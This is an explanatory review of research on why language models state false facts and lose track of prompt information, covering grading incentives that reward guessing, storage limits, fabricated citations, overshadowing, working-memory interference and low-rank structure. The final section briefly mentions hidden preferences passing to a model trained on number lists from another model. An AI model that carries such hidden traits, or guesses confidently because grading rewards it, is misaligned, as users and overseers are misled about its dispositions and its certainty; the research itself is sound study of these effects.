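Post-training could remove many of these errors, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes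 hallucinations* (2026), published by the same group in *Nature*, makes the same case.

### When rules and facts share the same memory

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend the storage argument to facts that follow from rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that knows the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother without having stored that fact. But it still has to store the first two facts, which they call atomic.

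They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts: the rules, the atomic facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. The last part is useless for telling true from false. If a model recognizes every atomic fact, the share of false ones it accepts is at least

β ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen) / n₁)

C is the total amount of information, C_rule and C_gen are the minimum amounts that go to rules and to the record of examples, and n₁ is the number of atomic facts. The formula measures information in *nats*, each worth about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model has 700,000 bits for 100,000 atomic facts. If all of it goes to the facts, each gets 7 bits and the lowest possible rate of false acceptance is 0.8%. If rules take up 200,000 bits, each fact gets 5 bits and the lowest possible rate rises to 3.1%. A model can therefore get better at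 reasoning while getting worse at rejecting false facts, although rules also save memory because the model doesn't have to store their consequences.

Xu and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on artificial family-like relations. With the number of training examples held constant, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of the same size accept more false atomic facts, though larger models accepted fewer. Adding more examples of facts derived from rules did not always help, and small and medium-sized models usually did best with an intermediate share of these examples.

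The experiments' error counts are harder to interpret because the acceptance threshold was the lowest probability that the model gave to any true fact, including derived facts it had not seen in training. If the model failed to work out even one derived fact, that could lower the threshold and raise the number of false atomic facts above it. The experiments also did not measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts.

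### Consequences for abstention and retrieval

Limited storage and limited evidence can both cause false answers in the same model, but they lead to different predictions:

| Change | If storage is the cause | If missing evidence and grading are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every fact many times, with too few parameters to store them all | False answers remain | False answers become rare in pretraining |
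| Enlarge the model, with the same data | Fewer false answers | Little change for facts missing from the data |
| Ask the same question repeatedly | The same few false answers recur | False answers vary widely |
| Reward "I don't know" | Helps only if the model gives up some true answers | Helps wherever the model can tell that it is unsure |

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. This looks more like guessing than like recalling a false date stored as confidently as a fact, though a stored shortlist of dates could produce the same result.

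If the model is guessing, its answers contain a sign of its uncertainty, and better grading could teach it to abstain. If a false statement has exactly the same confidence as the facts, the model has no basis for abstaining. But a model could use its memory differently from the start. With 6.6 bits per fact, the formulas of both storage papers give these limits:

| Share of facts the model accepts | Lowest possible share of non-facts it accepts |
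|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

If a model gave up half the facts, its chance of accepting some false birthday for an unknown person would fall from 97% to about 1%. A threshold applied after training can't achieve this if the model is optimal under log loss, because the model has already spread its memory over all the facts. Training would instead have to penalize false acceptance much more heavily than forgetting.

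Retrieval gives the model relevant documents along with the question, so the model does not have to store the fact in its parameters. Both storage papers recommend it for this reason. Retrieval also supplies evidence that was missing from the training data, so it should help under either explanation. However, when a search finds nothing useful, a model trained on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining still has an incentive to guess.

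## Predicting fabricated references from model size and topic frequency

References to scholarly papers are a good test of factual recall because a model cannot work out a paper's authors, year and journal from general knowledge, and anyone can look the paper up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that a model's parameter count and the number of scholarly works on a topic together predict fairly well how accurate the model's references on that topic will be. They attribute the errors to interference between overlapping representations. If they are right, fabricated references result from too few dimensions as well as too little storage.

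### Scoring 8,913 references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The prompt required a list without commentary, which discouraged models from responding that they could not list ten real papers. The models produced 8,913 references in total.

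An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference in several indexes and compared its details with the closest match. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and venue 15% each. A matching detail scores 1, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, an unconfirmed detail 0 and a contradicted one −1. Missing details don't count, and negative totals become zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores

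(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

Kimi K2, one of the 38 models, then rated each reference's relevance to the topic as 0, 0.5 or 1. A reference's quality is the product of the two scores.

Four people checked 288 references by hand, and SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. It never accepted a fabricated reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper that was cited with at least one wrong detail. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the team excluded Smith's ratings from these figures. If SourceVerify has more trouble finding obscure papers, these misses could still bias the results by making fabrication rates on rare topics look higher than they are.

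### From overlapping vectors to a sigmoid

The explanation assumes that a model represents each fact by a vector in a space with N effective dimensions. Another fact then disturbs the reading by about 1/√N, the typical overlap of two random vectors of length 1. The signal should be stronger for facts that occur more often in training. If a fact's frequency is f and its signal grows as f^b, the signal-to-noise ratio is

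SNR = f^b / (1/√N) = f^b · √N

The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise. This is a simplification, since the total noise also depends on how many other facts are active.

Nobody knows N or f for these models, so Smith and colleagues assume that N grows as a power of the parameter count P, and f as a power of S, the number of works on the topic. The logarithm of the ratio is then a weighted sum of log P and log S, plus a constant. Papers on the same topic differ in fame, so a model's average score should rise gradually as the ratio increases. Smith and colleagues describe this rise with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*, between 0 and 1. With P in billions, their fitted formula is

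quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

The theory motivates this form but doesn't determine the three coefficients. They chose the logistic function for convenience.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic with 32 works, the sum in parentheses is 1.48 × 2.607 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19 ≈ −0.64, which gives a quality of 0.35. The same calculation for a smaller model and a more common topic gives:

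| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, ten times as many parameters make up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not used in the fit, scored 0.90 on climate change, where the formula predicts 0.91, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, where it predicts 0.56. By the published coefficients, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although Smith and colleagues put the figure at about 50 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models in the study.

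### How well the formula fits

The fit covers 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. They come from four families and have 1 to 405 billion parameters. Across the 384 combinations of model and topic, the formula explains 60% of the variance in quality (R² = 0.60). Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

Within single families, model size explains 74–94% of the variance. These figures use one average score per model, which removes the differences between topics, so the right comparison is the 79% that size explains in the averages of all 16 models. The families are also small. The 94% comes from six Llama models of only four sizes, and the 74% from three Mistral models. With three models, random scores would reach at least 74% about a third of the time.

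Models of the same size sometimes differ greatly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged only 0.05. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, but the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. The model gpt-oss-120b, which was not part of the fit, averaged 0.14, although the formula predicts about 0.5 for it on a typical topic. Differences this large suggest that training data and post-training matter a great deal. Quality increased with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models, and Grok 3 showed essentially no relationship.

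The weakest models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues suggest that the number of effective dimensions falls almost to zero below a size that differs between model families. This would explain the floor, but they have not measured this drop independently. Between the floor and the ceiling, models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong.

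### Frequent papers and broad topics

The number of works on a topic is an indirect measure of how often a particular paper appeared in a model's training data. A broad topic also gives the model more papers to choose from. When asked about energy, it can list the ten papers it recalls best out of millions, so it could fabricate fewer references there even if the average energy paper appeared in the training data no more often than the average paper on rural school dropout.

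Citation counts reflect the frequency of individual papers more closely than topic frequency does. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models therefore seem to also recall less-cited papers, as the formula implies.

Other studies found similar patterns within a single model, where size is constant. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 on computer science topics. Among the 81 that corresponded to real papers, the similarity between the generated and true details correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost verbatim for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation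 Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less studied.

### Other routes to the same curve

The main objection to the interference account is that other mechanisms would produce the same curve. Smith and colleagues concede this, saying that their data are consistent with the sigmoid but do not rule out alternatives to it. They did not measure interference in any of the models, and their formula does not include model width.

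A model with limited storage should keep the facts that reduce its training loss most, which are generally the most frequent ones. It should therefore store a fact only if the fact's frequency f exceeds a threshold, which falls as the model grows. If the threshold falls as a power of the parameter count P, recall again depends on a weighted sum of log P and log f.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derived such a threshold in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* and tested it by training models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The threshold frequency fell roughly as the parameter count to the power −1.15, close to the −1.28 they had predicted from how loss on web text depends on model size. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. This would agree with the factor of 1,600 in the reference study if a paper's frequency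 grew as the number of works on its topic to the power 0.36. The interference account also depends on unmeasured exponents, so the fitted coefficients can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

Differences in exposure could also produce the curve, if larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. But repetition alone does not explain Gu and colleagues' results. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. At two bits per parameter, it had room for more than 400 bits per biography and needed only about 50. Their explanation is that the model gained more by using its capacity for web text. In another experiment, discarding 44% of the biographies made the rest more frequent, and a 410-million-parameter model's recall of the full original set rose from near zero to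 40%.

Mixture-of-experts models can help distinguish the effects of storage from those of width. Their feed-forward layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Adding experts increases the number of parameters without widening the residual stream. Smith and colleagues found that these models follow roughly the same trend as dense ones when all their parameters are counted, and infer that total parameters determine the noise. But if N grows with every added expert, it no longer measures the width of the residual stream, and interference becomes hard to distinguish from limited storage.

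*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Overall, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy, though this figure is probably somewhat inflated because the paper dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not. At each level, accuracy follows a sigmoid as model size increases, which the paper explains by storage alone. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the parameters active for each token (R² = 0.67 against 0.41).

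*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compares dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same text. At equal total size, the mixture-of-experts models roughly matched the dense ones on world knowledge, despite having far fewer active parameters, but did worse on mathematics and commonsense reasoning. The paper also proves that a one-layer model needs a minimum width to solve some graph problems, however many experts it has. Width may therefore matter more for combining information in the prompt than for storing facts.

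### When a popular fact displaces a rare one

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *knowledge overshadowing*, it overlooks the part of a question that calls for a rare answer and gives the popular answer to a similar question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a well-known paper on scaling laws, as the author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title.

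To study this effect, they trained models on artificial statements that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, one of them 2 to 100 times as frequent as the other. The rate at which the common ending replaced the rare one increased linearly with the logarithm of this ratio. It also increased with model size, whereas size had the opposite effect in the reference study. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported the same trend with size after fine-tuning, though its five models came from different families.

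The two size effects can coexist. A larger model may recall more papers overall and still be more likely to follow a strong pattern when two similar facts compete. But the interference account, in which larger models always have less noise, does not predict this combination.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the rare answers. Their method hides the overlooked word, measures the log probability of each answer without it, and subtracts that from the answer's original log probability. In a Llama 2 model, this raised accuracy on an artificial test from 20.8% to 46.8%. The model must therefore have stored at least some of the rare facts it had gotten wrong. Overlapping vectors could cause the competition between answers, but a model with ample dimensions could also learn to rely too heavily on the words that two questions share.

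### Recall without attention

Errors in recall could also come from attention. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared five pairs of similarly sized models. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, which instead carries information forward in a fixed-size state. Both families had the same training text and tokenizer.

On 200 difficult factual questions, the two models with 2.8 billion parameters each got three right, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Sadi and colleagues conclude that removing attention left free recall unchanged, but acknowledge that scores this low could hide a smaller effect. The models did differ on easier questions about 111 facts, such as capitals and currencies. The largest Mamba model recalled 103 without any context, and the largest Pythia model recalled 95. Mamba recalled more in all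 five pairs, by as much as 97 to 27. Attention is evidently not necessary for recalling facts, but other differences between the architectures may affect recall.

The architectures differed more clearly when the prompt contained a false statement about one of the 111 facts. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. The gap remained for facts that both models had stored, so storing a fact did not keep the attention models from repeating a falsehood in the prompt.

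In a second study, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which one of three instruction-tuned models stated a wrong fact and then elaborated on it. When asked for the fact again on its own, the models were right in only two cases. Unlike many overshadowed facts, the correct facts seem to have been missing or inaccessible from the start.

These comparisons don't test whether width or storage limits recall. The paired models have similar parameter counts, and Mamba also has a residual stream, so both explanations predict roughly similar recall.

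### Separating width from parameter count

Basareh and colleagues came close to separating width from parameter count by adding layers to very small transformers with a fixed width of 8. The number of facts the models could memorize grew roughly as the number of layers to the power 0.65, so doubling the layers increased it by about 57%. Adding parameters without adding width therefore helped, but less than proportionally, perhaps because width had become limiting or because deeper models are harder to train within a fixed budget.

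A decisive experiment would vary width and parameter count independently in larger models. Researchers could train models with 2 billion parameters and widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, giving the narrower models more layers or experts to keep the total the same. A second set of models would have the same width but different parameter counts. The training text would include invented papers at controlled frequencies, so researchers wouldn't have to estimate exposure from citation counts.

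The two explanations predict very different results when a model's width doubles but its parameter count stays fixed. Smith and colleagues illustrate their theory by equating N with the width, and parameter counts in ordinary model families grow roughly as the width to the power 2.52. If only width mattered, doubling it should therefore improve recall as much as moving to an ordinary model with 5.7 times as many parameters. By the fitted formula, this would raise a quality score of 0.50 to about 0.75. If only storage mattered, the score would stay at 0.50.

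Changing the number of layers or experts could also affect learning, so the experiment would need to test for interference directly. If overlap causes the errors, the wrong details should come mainly from papers whose vectors overlap with the correct paper's vector, and removing those vectors from the residual stream should restore the right answer more often than removing random ones.

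## Losing track of items that are still in the context

Language models also make mistakes about information in their prompts. A user might set a budget, revise it twice, and get a plan based on the first figure. The latest figure is still in the prompt and attention can access it, so the error must arise when the model retrieves information or when it uses what it retrieved.

### A match two letters back

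Psychologists measure people's working memory with the *N-back task*. Letters appear one at a time, and for each letter the person says whether it matches the one N places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, R, S, L, R with N = 2, the third letter is a match because the first is also K. The final R is not a match because the letter two places back is S. It is a *lure*, a letter that repeats an earlier one at the wrong distance, in this case three places back. People often mistake lures for matches, which suggests that they remember the letter but confuse its position.

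Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters. The correct answers to all earlier letters were filled in, so one mistake could not lead to another. The measure of performance was *sensitivity*:

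d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while a hit rate of 81% with a false-alarm rate of 23% gives about 1.6.

Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Even the largest model's sensitivity fell from 4.28 to 1.15. Most of the false alarms came from lures. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79% of the lures next to the target position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

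*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, by Hu and Lewis, raises the concern that poor scores could also mean a model has misunderstood the task. Gong checked whether each model's answers fitted a different distance better than the requested one. They did in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or more, so misunderstanding explains little of the decline.

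### Finding the letter without using its position

One explanation is that attention is imprecise. The softmax divides attention among all earlier positions, so a model that can't sharply distinguish neighboring positions will partly read the wrong letter. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggested that attention was responsible for the decline. The other explanation is interference: attention finds the right item, but the content of other items distorts the decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models hold several items in entangled representations, and that suppressing some of this content improves recall.

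To compare the two explanations, Gong identified the attention heads that matter most for the task, then examined where they attended when the model missed a true match. The top heads gave a neighboring line of the prompt more attention than the target's line in a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3, and 8% at N = 4.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to the pattern in these medians. Its attention was off target in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. The selected heads also mattered less in this model, so other heads may have attended to the target, but the measurements don't show that they did.

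Attention to the target is also weak evidence that a model can count back N places. When the models correctly rejected non-matches, the same heads favored the target only about 25% of the time, so the heads seem to search for the current letter instead. That search finds the target on a match even if the model doesn't track how far back it is, but it finds the wrong line on a lure. In 91–96% of lure false alarms, a neighboring line got more attention than the target. To answer correctly, the model also has to use the letter's distance.

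Information about the distance is present in the residual stream. Gong trained a linear probe to separate matches from lures. The probe's score was the probability that it gave a random match a higher value than a random lure, where 0.5 is chance. The median score was 1.00 at N = 2, compared with 0.63 for the model's own preference for answering "match". The probe also identified 95% of the lures that the model had labeled as matches. Since a probe can detect information that the model never uses, Gong also changed the models' internal vectors.

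### Weakening the competing letters

The average vectors for the 20 letters in the task span 19 directions of the residual stream. At every layer, Gong halved each earlier letter's component along these directions, except the target's. This made it harder to tell which letter each distractor was but left the letters' positions intact. Other interventions sharpened the attention of the three most important heads or replaced the output of the top ten heads with its average.

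| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| The same for a random set of 19 directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content (N = 2 and 3 only) | −1.54 |
| Average out the top ten heads | −0.93 |
| Average out ten random heads | 0.00 |

Weakening the distractors helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the models where Gong recorded both rates at N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate hardly changed. This is causal evidence for interference because weakening the competing content reduced errors. The control, which disturbed the vectors in random directions, did not help.

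Gong uses a simple formula to explain why sharpening attention achieves so little:

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the separation between matches and non-matches that comes from the target, and β is the bias that distractors add, which is negative if lures make non-matches look like matches. σ_D is the noise from the distractors, σ_z is the noise from everything else, and α is the fraction of the distractors' content that the intervention removes. If S = 3, β = −1 and both noise terms are 1, then d′ is 1.41. Removing half the distractors' content raises it to 2.24, because the bias and the noise both shrink. Sharpening one head removes only what that head contributes, while many other heads keep adding distractor content. The formula predicts that removing all the content would help most, but in the real models, removing all of it gained less than removing half (+0.46).

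A weakness of the intervention is that the experimenter must know where the target is. Afterwards, the target is the only earlier letter at full strength, which in effect marks it for the model. Attention scores depend on the same vectors, so a weakened lure should also attract less attention. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that competing letters cause errors, but weaker evidence that they compete after the attention step. Gong also replicated the intervention of Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers, and found that it raised d′ by only 0.11.

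### Interference without a shortage of dimensions

Features have to overlap when a model stores more of them than it has room for, but the N-back task doesn't seem to require that many. Storing 24 letters in separate sets of 19 directions would take 456 dimensions, and the narrowest model in the study has 512. Real models also need room for other features, but the wider ones have thousands of dimensions.

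Small transformers trained only on this task provide better evidence. Models with two layers, a width of 128 and learned position codes reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. The first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters, so the model never has to hold the whole sequence in one vector. Models with a single attention layer and no residual stream can't make this comparison directly. Their d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6, although most of them were four times as wide.

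Weakening the distractors tended to help larger models more, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow residual streams caused the interference, since larger models have wider streams. At N = 3, it raised the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-14B from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 the model reached at N = 2 without this change. The pretrained models seem to have learned a way of representing recent items that works poorly for this task, perhaps because ordinary text rarely requires counting back an exact number of places.

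### How many assignments a model can keep apart

Many practical tasks require *binding*, or keeping track of which value belongs to which item. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many bindings a model can handle. Each prompt assigned one-word tasks to entities, sometimes added unrelated text, and asked for one entity's task. A model's threshold is the smallest number of assignments at which its recall falls below the midpoint between chance and its recall of a single assignment.

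For models with up to 3 billion parameters, they also fitted smooth recall curves. The number of assignments at the midpoint of these curves grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.82, so a model ten times larger could handle about 6.6 times as many. The fit covers only 11 models from four families, and the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25.

A coarser test of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave a different picture. The table adds the models' published widths to the thresholds for two families:

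| Model | Width | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 24 (the test's maximum) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 16 |

The largest of these Pythia models has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest and is five times as wide, yet the threshold stays between 3 and 6 across the range. If the power law held over this range, capacity would grow about 16-fold. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-3B have the same width, but their thresholds are 4 and 24. So neither size nor width alone can determine the limit.

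Training seems to matter more. The median threshold was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. These recipes differ in data, tokenizer and architecture, among other things, so the comparison doesn't identify which differences helped. Two exceptions are the older OPT-6.7B, which reached the maximum of 24, and the newer OLMoE, which reached only 6. Among the models with up to 3 billion parameters, recipe made no detectable difference once Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for size, but only three of those models were new. Instruction tuning didn't change the threshold of OLMo-2-7B, which was 16 at every stage of post-training.

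Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether overlapping vectors explain individual errors. In seven models, an assignment's position in the list predicted errors with a score of 0.59 to 0.84, on the same scale as Gong's probe. Adding the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the score by at most 0.005. When a model gave the wrong task, it named the task of the entity with the most similar vector no more often than chance. But they measured the vectors at the entity's name, which comes before its task in the prompt, so the vectors can't contain the task. Overlap between later vectors that do contain it could still cause errors.

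*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) gives an account of binding that does not depend on width. It describes three ways a model can retrieve a bound item: by the position of its group in the list, by the name in the question, or by a pointer to the answer itself. According to Ravulapalli and Chadha's summary, the positional signal becomes noisy as the list grows. More dimensions would not necessarily make that signal more precise.

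### Values that later text replaces

A prompt often contains several values for the same item, and only the last is still valid. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models lists like this, with up to 46 items and 3 to 400 values per item in mixed order, then asked for the latest value of every item.

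Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. Most errors were earlier values of the same item, though at the highest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Old information was disrupting the recall of newer information, an effect psychologists call *proactive interference*.

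A longer list also makes the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept input length constant and varied only how many of the 46 items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was close to 100% for two items and below 5% for all 46. Input length alone can't explain the drop, and neither can the number of outdated values per item, since both stayed the same. The drop must come from tracking and reporting more items at once, which may not be the same problem as ignoring old values.

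Telling a model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The old values were still in the prompt, so the improvement must have come from how the model processed them. Step-by-step reasoning improved results in only one of four comparisons.

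*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) extended this test to 39 models and also asked for the first value of each item. As the number of values per item rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% for the first value and from 94% to 3% for the latest. Model size explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled first values, but only 6% for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that larger models have more room to keep early values separate, while favoring recent values depends on attention. They didn't examine the models' internals, and their size estimates are doubtful. For example, they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each.

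The effect was much weaker in some models than in others. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 22 on a measure that summarizes accuracy on the latest value across all list lengths and has a maximum of about 188. But o1 tied for the best score on first values, so these differences are hard to attribute to a general shortage of memory.

Numerical precision may also affect how well a model keeps track of items. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, amplifies interference from overwritten values. Quantization doesn't change the model's width, so this interference can get worse without any loss of dimensions.

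### Long tasks and newer models

These findings matter for instructions that accumulate over a long task. A user may ask an assistant to leave certain files alone, change the output format, and later withdraw one of the restrictions. The assistant then has to track what each rule applies to and ignore rules that have been replaced or withdrawn. When it fails, the user may get no warning. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, more than 97% of wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

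A model that answers single questions accurately may still often fail to recall all the rules it was given. If it recalls each of ten rules 95% of the time, the chance that it recalls all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the errors occur together. If the errors are independent, the chance is about 60%. A model can also recall a rule without obeying it, and Ravulapalli and Chadha did not measure obedience.

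Newer models are much better at finding one item among several similar ones. The MRCR test places near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the response to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, with eight such requests in 512,000 to 1 million tokens, the model scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At half that length, it scored 100%. These results involve eight similar requests, far fewer than the hundreds of items in the tests of overwritten values, so they don't show that the problem has disappeared. *StateBench* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, more closely resembles long tasks because it tests whether models can follow entities whose properties change throughout a document.

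Finding an item is also easier than rearranging several. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models of the time. The models repeated sequences of digits almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse them.

None of these behavioral tests shows whether the newest models have less internal interference or have learned to work around it. Gong's interventions cover models only up to 14 billion parameters and use only letters. The binding study covers assignments that never change. No experiment in this group varied only the width of the residual stream in a pretrained model.

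OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. It says GPT-6 Astra does this less. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the model can also keep notes during long tasks and search earlier parts of the conversation. If the model updates these notes to list only the current requirements, fewer outdated requirements would compete with the current ones.

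## Low-rank structure across prompts and the transfer of hidden preferences

The rank of the output layer limits what a model can predict one token at a time. In 2025, researchers found a different kind of low rank in longer responses, where a trained model's responses to one prompt are roughly a weighted combination of its responses to other prompts. Another group reported that year that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a model that has that preference. Researchers have since proposed both kinds of low rank as explanations for how such preferences pass from one model to another.

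### A table of prompts and continuations

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines the *extended logit matrix*, which has a row for every prompt and a column for every pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit for the token after the prompt and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For example, the row for "The capital of Australia is" and the column for "a city called" plus "Canberra" contain this value for "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is a city called". A row that covers all continuations up to some length contains everything needed to generate a response of that length.

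A narrow output layer does not force this matrix to have low rank. Suppose a model of width 1 only ever answers "yes" or "no", and gives "yes" these logits:

| Prompt | "Is it red?" | "Is it blue?" | "Is it green?" | "Is it gold?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The password is red." | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "The password is blue." | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "The password is green." | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "The password is gold." | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

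This table has rank 4, and with 1,000 passwords it would have rank 1,000, even though a single number is enough to choose between "yes" and "no". The layers below the output compute a new final vector for each combination of prompt and continuation, and the output layer's rank does not limit how those vectors vary.

Golowich and colleagues measured parts of this matrix in a range of open models, using up to 10,000 text fragments as prompts and up to 10,000 as continuations. For each continuation, they kept the 50 most likely next tokens. In OLMo 7B, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536, and larger matrices followed the same curve as smaller ones. They also compared the model's next-token distributions with those of the best approximation at each rank, and the average divergence between the two fell as a power of the rank.

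If singular values fall faster than i^−1/2, some fixed rank achieves any given relative error, however many prompts and continuations one adds, but if they fall more slowly, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.37, below the 1/2 threshold, so the low-rank structure comes from training. The approximation error dropped sharply near the start of pretraining, then rose slowly toward its final value, so the structure appears early.

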